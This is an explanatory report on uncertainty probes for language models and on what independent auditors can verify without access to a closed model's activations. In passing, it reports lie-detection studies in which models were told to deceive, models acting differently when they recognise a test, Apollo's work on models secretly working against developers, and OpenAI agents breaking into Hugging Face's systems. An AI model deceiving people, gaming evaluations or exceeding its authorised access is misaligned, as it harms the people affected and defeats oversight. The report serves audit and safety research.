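On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states had no general advantage over another model's in predicting whether its answers were correct. In mathematics, peer probes did as well as the model's own probe for all three targets. On factual questions, they did as well for Llama and Qwen, but Gemma's own probe was slightly ahead. Gemma's hidden states may simply represent questions better, since they were usually also the best peer states for predicting the other models' correctness.

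#### Why agreement can hide a difference

These models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. This makes the tie hard to interpret, as an invented example with 1,000 questions shows:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 700 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a probe on the surrogate predicts the surrogate's own correctness perfectly and contains no other information. When used to predict the target's correctness, it is right on the 800 questions where both models are right or both are wrong, and wrong on the other 200. It catches the 100 errors that both models make, misses the 100 that only the target makes, and flags 100 of the target's correct answers as wrong. Its AUROC for the target is still 0.69, which looks respectable for a probe with no access to the target.

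So a tie on the full test set could have two explanations. Perhaps neither model's hidden states contain anything specific to that model, or perhaps both do, and the surrogate's signal about itself is a good enough substitute on the questions where the two models agree.

Ashuach and colleagues separated these explanations by testing the probes only on questions where the target and the peer disagreed. In the example, the surrogate is right on these 200 questions exactly when the target is wrong, so a perfect predictor of the surrogate's correctness would rank every pair backwards and have an AUROC of 0. They trained the probes on all questions. If they had trained on the disagreements alone, a peer probe could have learned to reverse the peer's signal, and the test would no longer have separated the explanations.

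#### Results where the models disagree

On these subsets, the target's own probe beat the best peer probe in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the peer probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. For example, an increase from 0.50 to 0.525 would close 5% of the gap. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave the same pattern.

The researchers then added Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a peer for the other models. This table shows the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best peer probe, averaged over layers. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

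| Target | Mintaka, all | TriviaQA, all | HotpotQA, all | Mintaka, disagree | TriviaQA, disagree | HotpotQA, disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017* | +0.018* | +0.021* | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* |

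The Qwen3-32B row comes closest to the situation of someone using a closed model, because the peer models are much smaller than the target. On the full test sets, the smaller models' hidden states predicted Qwen3-32B's correctness at least as well as its own hidden states did. Its own states predicted better only on questions where the models disagreed, and only in two of the three datasets.

The gains are small and start from a low level. The reported differences and percentages imply that the three smaller targets' own probes had AUROCs between about 0.50 and 0.57 on the disagreements, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. Ashuach and colleagues attribute the drop to models disagreeing mostly on borderline questions, which are harder to predict.

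They also considered whether borderline questions might favour a model's own probe for reasons unrelated to private information. They argue that extra difficulty should hurt all the probes equally, whereas the peer probes lost more. This argument isn't conclusive, because the subset consists of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. Any information that the peer's states contain about the peer therefore pushes its probe towards the wrong answer. The gap shows that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but it combines the benefit of using the target's states with the harm of using the peer's. The results on the full test sets are a better guide to whether a surrogate is good enough for ordinary questions.

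#### Layers and subjects

In factual tasks, the gap is about zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from roughly layer 10 to 15 (a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the probed layers), and grows from there. At the best layer, the three smaller models' own probes led by 3 to 8 points on the disagreements, more than the layer averages in the table. This fits the idea that the private part of the signal comes from recall, since Cheang and colleagues report that the middle layers pass information about the subject to the position where the model writes its answer.

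In mathematics, probes on a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage over probes on another model's hidden states (peer probes) at any layer, even where the models disagreed. On MATH, the peer probes were ahead by 0.004 to 0.011 on average. On GSM1K, they beat the three smaller target models' own probes by 9 to 15 points at the best layer, although each pair of these models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. Whether a model solves a maths problem seems to depend mostly on the problem's structure, which other models' hidden states also reflect.

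Even on factual questions, the probes mostly use familiarity with the things the question mentions. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced questions to their names and nouns, probes on the shortened text kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the three factual datasets. Seo and colleagues are therefore right that a high probe score mostly reflects the question, though the disagreement results show that a small part of the score on factual questions does not.

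### Other routes to the same information

A model's outputs also depend on what it has learned, so an outsider may be able to get some of its private information without activations, for example by asking the model. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether probes follow the truth or the model's own judgement of its answer, which usually agree. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, asked each model whether its answers were correct, and examined the cases where its judgement was wrong. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then give an 86% probability that this is correct.

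Lu fitted a direction in the hidden states that separated right answers from wrong ones, without using the models' opinions. Lu then tested it in a different subject (maths to film trivia, or the reverse), on cases where the model's opinion was wrong. In all eight comparisons, the direction matched the model's opinion instead of the truth, tending to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu kept only cases where the model was confident in its verdict, so this doesn't show how often the model's opinion is wrong in normal use. But if a probe mostly picks up the model's opinion of its answer, a user can get at least part of the same information by asking for that opinion.

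*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measures how much a hidden-state probe adds to the output logits when a model checks whether something is valid and replies YES or NO. Without any training, the difference between the two logits scored 0.887 to 0.980 at ranking the cases, where 1 is perfect. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' replies were less reliable than the logit difference because the cutoff between YES and NO was in the wrong place, and moving it fixed the problem. Using the logit difference requires access to logprobs, and this task is easier to score than open-ended answers.

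Seo and colleagues found something similar with factual questions. They told Llama 3 8B to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it assigned to candidates for the first token. On ParaRel questions from unfamiliar subject areas, this simple score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the hidden-state probe.

#### Reading the reasoning instead

Another approach is to read what the model writes before it answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model attempted logic puzzles whose answer is True, False or Unknown. Kirin used the first 48 tokens of each attempt to try to predict whether the final answer would be right, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer by then.

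A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities of the same tokens gave 0.515. The probe also clearly beat a simple classifier based on word frequencies (TF-IDF), which used only the visible text and had 0.641. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens, matched the probe with 0.770. This match is fragile, since the test included only 45 wrong answers, and DeBERTa's score dropped to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each attempt by its first stated answer instead of its last.

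On a larger set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities combined with six facts related to difficulty, such as the number of rules and the length of the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for hidden states alone. Combining all of these raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the improvement was not clearly different from zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle, so difficulty could not explain a difference in probe scores. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so the hidden states contain information about more than the puzzle's difficulty. The word-frequency classifier scored it higher in 75%. Both seem to detect mainly that the model is about to commit to an answer too early, which is visible in the text. On GSM8K maths problems, the probe chose correctly in only 53% of pairs, which is within the range of chance.

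Users of closed reasoning models mostly see only summaries of the reasoning. Evidence from one small model and one type of puzzle suggests that this could limit them about as much as not having access to activations.

### How far the results apply to closed models

All of these studies used open-weight models, and the own-versus-peer comparison included none above 32 billion parameters. Small models also differ in how much a probe adds. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared hidden-state probes with the best of four classifiers that used only information about the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy on Kazei's own benchmark, a gain within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, it added 21 to 25 points on two public datasets, about two to six times as much as for Qwen on the same data.

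Model size doesn't seem to explain this, since moving to Qwen3-4B changed Qwen's result by less than 2 points. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions that they tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe no such step. If this training strengthened the signal, which Kazei didn't test, the gap for a closed model could depend on training methods that its developer hasn't published. Kazei also didn't compare Llama's hidden states with another model's, so a good surrogate model might recover part of the 21 to 25 points.

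Ashuach and colleagues applied their probes only to the question. By the end of an answer, the target model has tried to recall the fact, so its hidden states may contain more private information than they did before it answered. A surrogate that processes the finished answer also gets more information, so the gap between the two could widen or narrow.

When the closed model is much stronger than the surrogate, relying on the surrogate can also cause many false alarms. If the closed model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and the surrogate would get 800, the closed model makes only 50 errors and correctly answers at least 150 questions that the surrogate would get wrong. A probe that mostly tracks what is hard for the surrogate would wrongly flag many of those questions. It might miss few of the closed model's errors, but the ones it missed would include those that only the closed model makes.

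Without access to a closed model's hidden states, an outsider can test only the surrogate probe. With graded answers from both models, they can measure its AUROC on all questions and on those where the models disagree. A low AUROC on the disagreements shows where the surrogate fails, but not whether a probe on the closed model's own states would do better. Cheang and colleagues say they left commercial models out of their analysis because of the same access restriction. The provider could train a probe on its own model's hidden states, test it on the same graded questions, and publish both probes' AUROCs without releasing weights or activations.

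## What can independent evaluators check without activations?

Independent evaluators, such as academics and safety auditors, can check claims about what a closed model writes by sending it questions and grading the replies. To check claims about what its hidden states contain, or about a probe that reads them, they need activations, which outsiders almost never get. If a provider published an AUROC for a probe on its own model, readers would have to trust the figure.

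### Claims that outsiders can test

Suppose a provider claims that its model gets 95% of factual questions right. An evaluator writes 1,000 new questions, so that the model can't have seen them in training, and finds that it answers 910 correctly. The standard error is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain the four-point gap. The new questions may be harder than the provider's, but the evaluator can check this by running a few other models on both sets.

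Consistency is just as easy to test. If the provider claims that rephrasing a question doesn't change the answer, the evaluator can ask 300 questions in five wordings each and count the questions for which the meaning of the answer changes. If there are 60, the claim fails for one question in five.

To test the calibration of stated confidence, the evaluator also asks the model how sure it is of each answer. Suppose the model states a confidence of about 0.9 for 400 answers and 280 of them are right. Its accuracy on these answers is 70%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the model is clearly overconfident at this level.

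For claims about a model's average behavior, asking more questions usually helps, while internal access adds little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* on 1,650 small classifiers that made yes-or-no predictions for two groups. A neural network acted as the auditor and estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for the two groups. When the auditing network was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. Accuracy and calibration are also averages over outputs, so internal access probably adds little there too, although these classifiers had only five inputs each and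 were very different from language models.

### Claims that outsiders can't test

Preference training adjusts a language model using people's judgements of which answers are better. If people prefer confident answers, this training can make the model sound surer than it should. A provider might admit this but claim that the model's hidden states still contain a well-calibrated uncertainty signal that a probe can read.

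An outsider can measure a model's overconfidence after preference training, but the training may have damaged the internal uncertainty signal or changed only how the model expresses confidence. Both could produce the same replies. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need hidden states from the model before and after the training, recorded on the same graded questions, and the AUROC and ECE of a probe fitted to each version.

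Xi and colleagues could compare a hidden-state probe with the model's stated confidence on Qwen3-14B because its weights are open. The probe was far better calibrated. For a closed model, an outsider can measure only the stated confidence of the two.

An evaluator who sees only a system's final answers can't work out how good the provider's probe is. Suppose a provider claims that its probe catches 80% of wrong answers, and a stronger model then answers the flagged questions again. If the first model makes 100 errors on 1,000 questions, the probe catches 80 of them and the stronger model corrects half of those, 60 errors remain. If the probe had caught only 40 errors and the stronger model had corrected them all, 60 would also remain. The evaluator would measure 94% accuracy in both cases.

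Evaluators without access to activations need the probe's score for each answer and a list of which questions the provider used for training and which for testing. If the provider returned the scores through its API, outsiders could test them like any other output. The evaluator should also choose the test questions, because probes tend to do worse on unfamiliar datasets, and a provider can honestly report a high AUROC that holds only for questions like those in the probe's training data.

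Without activations, independent evaluators can't check whether a probe still works after a model update. Suppose a provider updates a model, raising its accuracy from 92% to 93%, and keeps the old probe. If the update also shifts the hidden states and the probe's AUROC drops from 0.85 to 0.65, an outsider would see only the improvement in accuracy.

Only the provider can measure how much a model update worsens the probe's performance. To check this, an evaluator would need the probe's scores on a fixed set of graded questions before and after the update, and would need to know whether the provider had refitted the probe. A surrogate model doesn't help with any of these claims, because it has different hidden states.

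### How much access do auditors need?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only outputs miss too much. They count any partial access as grey-box, including access to some activations, so their categories differ slightly from the ones used so far.

They argue that a black-box test can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try every input. Probes can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. If no classifier could tell from the model's hidden states whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics than any number of sample conversations.

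If several types of probe, trained on thousands of graded answers, all fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, the model probably has no usable internal signal of uncertainty. A model that merely gives poor confidence figures when asked might still have such a signal. Failed probes aren't conclusive either, since the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or token, and Casper and colleagues describe these methods as imperfect.

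They also point out that a developer who knows the test can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor with access to activations can also change them while the model runs, which can expose failures that are hard to trigger with ordinary text. This is more useful for finding rare, dangerous behaviour than for measuring how often a model is wrong.

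#### The case for black-box access as a minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) examine what access every audit needs. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model itself. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so only the trained model shows how the system will behave. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every part.

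They conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access, for these reasons:

- It reveals little about the provider's technology.
- The auditor can choose the inputs, including situations that haven't come up yet, and can run the test before release.
- The same test works on any model, even if the developer changes the design.
- Repeating a test on an AI system is cheap, and the auditor sees how the system really behaves.

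Testing outputs makes it much easier to compare uncertainty across models. A regulator could run one set of questions on ten closed models and compare their calibration directly. With probes, it would have to choose a layer and train a new probe for each model, and a low AUROC could mean either that the model's signal is weak or that the regulator built a weak probe.

Black-box results may not match how a system behaves in practice, although Cen and Alur write that they are guaranteed to. The provider may give the auditor a different system from the one customers use, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

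Goyal and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction detected this at about chance level (AUROC about 0.50), however many queries it made. Access to the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. The models tested were again tiny classifiers, so these figures don't carry over to language models. But with language models too, faking a consistent set of activations should be harder than faking one answer.

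The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits miss some things, such as a developer's intentions and practices, and suggest adding logprobs or other information where needed. They propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states the claim first and then works out what evidence could refute it. By that rule, testing a claim about hidden states requires access to them.

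#### Measuring what activations add

Goyal and colleagues also measured how much activations help to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor trained a small neural network on labelled replies, first using the text alone, then adding a summary of the logprobs, then adding hidden states one layer at a time, starting nearest the output.

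The hidden layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could partly make up for missing activations:

| The auditor sees | 100 labelled replies | 3,000 labelled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text and logprobs, no hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 replies did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 replies. Making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

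These figures may overstate how much activations help. The system prompt told the model to lie, and the hidden states may contain traces of that instruction, which the auditor couldn't see in the text. The lies also differ from ordinary mistakes, because the model could give the right answer when it wasn't told to lie. When a model makes an ordinary mistake, its hidden states may not encode the right answer for a probe to find.

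The advantage also shrank on new kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. Here the auditor did best with text and logprobs, and adding hidden states made the results slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the larger inputs let the network learn details specific to its training examples.

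They conclude that audit rules should set access, data and computing power together, and that a company which refuses to share activations might offer more queries instead. This could be a reasonable trade for checking whether a particular reply is a lie, but not for checking whether the provider's own probe is any good, because evaluators can't learn that from any number of queries to the model.

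#### What evaluators get in practice

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the known voluntary audits of leading closed models had mainly looked at inputs and outputs. Two papers from January 2026 describe similar limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) reports that evaluators often get black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, and have days rather than weeks to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues) describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

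METR's June 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much access a well-connected evaluator can expect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). This is more than customers get, and the raw chain of thought could help estimate uncertainty. But the list doesn't include activations, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

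### Arrangements between full access and none

A provider can let someone test a probe without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for arrangements in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its parameters.

#### Running the probe on the provider's servers

An evaluator could test an uncertainty probe without ever seeing a hidden state:

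1. The evaluator sends several thousand questions. The provider's server generates the answers and saves one hidden state for each.
2. The evaluator grades the answers and sends back the grades for half of them.
3. The server fits a linear probe on that half and returns its scores for the other half.
4. The evaluator compares those scores with the grades that it kept back, and calculates the AUROC and ECE.

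Withholding half of the grades prevents the provider from adjusting the scores to fit the test, but it doesn't prove that the scores come from a probe. The provider could produce good scores another way, such as by sampling ten answers to each question. To confirm that a probe was used, the evaluator would need to inspect the code or use one of the technical guarantees described below.

The provider, for its part, has to worry about how much the scores reveal. If evaluators can choose the probe's weights themselves, each score gives away one fact about the hidden state, because the formula p = σ(w·h + b) can be turned around:

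log(p / (1 − p)) = w·h + b

With w = (1, 0, 0, ...) and b = 0, this gives the first number in h exactly. Repeating it with 4,096 different sets of weights would reveal a whole hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The server can prevent this by fitting the weights itself, rounding the scores and limiting the number of probes. An audit needs only a few probes, so these limits wouldn't hinder it much.

Researchers already do roughly this with open-weight models through the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs their code on its own machines. For closed models, Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5, which let customers change a model's parameters without receiving them. They also describe a proposal in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, but they note that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure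 is still an open research problem. Neither METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol nor the resources OpenAI named for its November 2026 assessments include a service for running probes.

#### Working inside the company

Evaluators can also work at the provider's offices. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. An evaluator on site could read hidden states on a company machine and leave with only the results.

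Providers have let outside researchers investigate on site, though not for uncertainty probes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days on site, had to stick to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI first allowed two days, and that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

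A larger programme followed in November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations and a set of protocols, including one for a secure on-site environment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of resources they can draw on, which includes model checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different stages), source code, training data and monitoring systems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms for each organisation:

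| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records; six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints; training and monitoring records |
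| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results; six weeks |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Analysis of model internals |

Only Goodfire's work clearly involves activations. Goodfire will also publish findings, but thezvi compares its work to contract work because the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR can sample outputs from checkpoints. None of the four tasks is about whether the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong.

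#### Technical guarantees

Some computing methods could let an evaluator trust a result without trusting the provider. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or change what happens inside, and lets others check which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The provider could commit to a particular set of weights, then prove that each probe score came from those weights and the agreed formula.

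Charnock and colleagues consider these methods promising but not ready for reliable use at scale, because they need to become easier to operate and more efficient for large computations. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all the parties to be online at the same time. A proof would also guarantee only that the provider ran the stated calculation, not that customers get answers from the same model.

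### What laws and pledges grant

The European Union has the broadest legal power that could cover access to activations. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording doesn't mention activations, but it is broad enough to include them. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 since August 2026 and can fine providers that refuse access.

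This power belongs to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints, so an academic or a customer can't use it. The Commission can use it only to check whether a provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It might want to examine an uncertainty probe if a provider relied on one in its safety case, but would have little reason to check an ordinary claim about reliability.

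The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, requires "appropriate" access for external evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, it leaves open what this means and refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. They match these standards to three levels of access:

- "Best practice" means black-box access, which they suggest for minor updates and low-risk models.
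- "The state of the art" means partial access, which in their definition can include logprobs and some activations.
- "More innovative" means full access to activations and gradients (which show how changing each parameter would affect the output).

The Code doesn't require providers to follow this interpretation, which also works badly for uncertainty probes. Minor updates are among the cases where evaluators would most need activations, because an update can break a probe without visibly changing the answers, but under this scheme evaluators would get only outputs. Under the Code, most evaluations should also get at least 20 business days, while the external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week.

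American state laws are less help to evaluators. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so no auditor has yet tested how much access it secures. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which can help customers find auditors and report bad ones but doesn't oblige providers to show auditors anything. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues point out that it defines these so narrowly that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

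In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Taken literally, these pledges would include access to activations, since an employee who studies probes can read them. METR has asked for code and infrastructure access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", according to Mother Jones.

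OpenAI's first programme doesn't meet that standard. Thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and can speak only to some employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced this in September, it was still working out what Faculty could see, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

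Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions and OpenAI denies seeking approval over full reports. Even with access to activations, an evaluator might therefore have to leave out results that the provider considers a trade secret.

In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI describes its November programme as part of meeting that commitment. But RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters, notes that the accord has no clear instructions on how to carry out the assessments. The accord therefore does not entitle evaluators to activations. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter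 asking for independent assessments with broad access to models.

### Why the research relies on open-weight models

Because of these limits, the published evidence on uncertainty probes comes largely from open-weight models. The studies covered so far used hidden-state probes for wrong answers on models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and many of the models had fewer than 15 billion. The claim that a probe would work on a closed frontier model is therefore an inference.

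The hidden states of closed models probably also contain some information about errors. Probes have worked on models from several companies, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, at sizes from a few billion to 70 billion parameters, and closed models process text in broadly the same way.

How much a probe would add on a closed model is much harder to predict, because the gains on open-weight models vary so much. In the lie detection tests by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor with only the reply text had an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, two models of similar size. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. The gains from Kazei's probes on Llama and Qwen models differed even more. The gain on a closed model could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

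The lack of access also distorts comparisons between methods. Researchers can test output-based methods on closed models but can test probes only on open-weight ones. If an output-based method looks good on GPT-4o-mini and a probe looks good on Llama 3.1 8B, the two may have been tested on different kinds of errors.

Developers can fill part of the gap by publishing results for their own models, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments. Charnock and colleagues point out that replication also requires the provider to keep a model version available after newer ones replace it. Embedded evaluators face limits too. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, although Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

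The experiment would be fairly small. An evaluator inside a company could give the same 10,000 questions to a closed model and two open-weight models, fit the same type of linear probe to each, and publish the three AUROCs. The evaluator would mostly need the provider's permission and time to grade the answers.

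## Should providers return an uncertainty score through the API?

Providers probably should return an uncertainty score, because they can do it without sharing activations and customers can test its accuracy. They could restore logprobs, run a probe on their own servers and return its score, or train the model to state its confidence in its reply. Of these, a probe score reveals the least about the model, and it takes almost no compute. Its main weaknesses are that it can mislead on unfamiliar questions and that customers cannot verify how it works.

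### Restoring logprobs

The 2026 O'Reilly article makes the most explicit demand, that providers return at least the top 20 logprobs over the entire output, including the reasoning. It claims this would cost almost nothing. Providers who want to keep their main API simple could offer logprobs through a separate, more advanced one.

Returning logprobs takes little extra computation, since the model calculates these probabilities anyway, but it greatly increases the amount of data sent. A 500-token answer would come with 10,000 logprobs, or 20 per token. At about 50 bytes each, including the token's text, they would add up to 500 KB, compared with about 2 KB for the answer. This is manageable, but it's a good reason to send logprobs only on request.

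A customer who receives logprobs still has to turn them into an uncertainty score. *HALT* (2026), for example, trains a small classifier on the sequence of logprobs, treated as a time series, to label responses as hallucinated or not. This method works with any model that returns token probabilities. Logprobs would also let researchers test some existing detectors on closed models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared detectors on open models, and 13 of them needed logits, hidden states or attention, so none of the 13 could run on the study's three closed frontier models. Five of them use logits, so logprobs might make up to five usable on closed models. The other eight need hidden states or attention, which would stay private.

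Including the reasoning creates a problem that the O'Reilly article doesn't discuss. A list of the top 20 tokens at each position nearly always contains the token that the model chose, so it would reveal the reasoning text that providers hide. This is consistent with the article's position, since the article also calls for providers to publish that text in full. A provider that refuses could return the logprob of each reasoning token without naming the token. That would still be useful, because a model may guess while it reasons, and the logprobs of the answer may not show it. For example, a model that wavers between 1932 and 1923 in its reasoning and settles on 1932 may then write 1932 in the answer with a probability of 0.99.

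Logprobs also help customers notice when a provider changes a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that logprobs vary slightly from call to call but are steady enough on average for continuous monitoring. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that checking GPT-4.1 every hour costs $0.14 a year and that the method has found several undisclosed changes. Chauvin asks providers to return logprobs especially for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where copying isn't a threat. This request is easier to grant than O'Reilly's, but it would help users of the most capable closed models least.

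### Returning a score from a probe

Returning a probe score would extend what O'Reilly and Chauvin ask for. Neither asks for one, and no provider appears to return one. The provider would read the hidden state on its own servers, put it through a probe and add a number such as 0.8 to the response. The weights, hidden states and reasoning would stay private. The customer wouldn't need a method or labelled answers to start using the score, although a few dozen labels would help to check it.

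Computing an uncertainty score from hidden states takes very little computation. *HALT* (2026), which stands for "Hallucination Assessment via Latent Testing" and is not the logprob method of the same name, reports that its hidden-state detector uses less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token. The detector runs while the model is writing, so it adds no delay.

Most of the cost would be staff time to grade answers, fit a probe for each new model and check it on the kinds of questions customers ask. Deng and colleagues showed that a provider can't simply reuse the old probe.

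For long answers, a score for each claim would be more useful than a single score for the whole answer. If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A calibrated score for the whole answer would be about 0.54, even though each claim is very likely right, and it wouldn't show the customer which claim to check. To score claims separately, the provider could have a small model split the answer into claims, which takes far more compute than the probe. It could also score every token, as Obeso and colleagues did with names and dates.

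#### The nearest products

The startup TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev on 15 September 2026. According to Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026), Jev takes a text and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. If the question is whether a comment is spam, it might return 0.98 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no". Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI have since made models with the same design.

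Jev's probabilities are about its own choices. A customer could ask it whether another model's answer is correct, but Jev, like the surrogates covered earlier, would have no access to that model's hidden states. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training method (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether anything like a probe produces the probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models*, the same paper, also cites the first independent comparison of such models, in which swapping the words "yes" and "no" between two descriptions changed about half of Jev's answers. A customer who words a question carelessly could get a precise-looking probability that mostly reflects the wording.

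Cleanlab, a software company, sells something closer to an uncertainty score for ordinary chat models. Its Trustworthy Language Model adds a trustworthiness score to every response and works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*). Cleanlab has no access to those models' activations, so the score must come from their outputs. The product suggests that some customers will pay for such a score, and the providers could compute one from much better information because they have the activations.

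### Training the model to state its confidence

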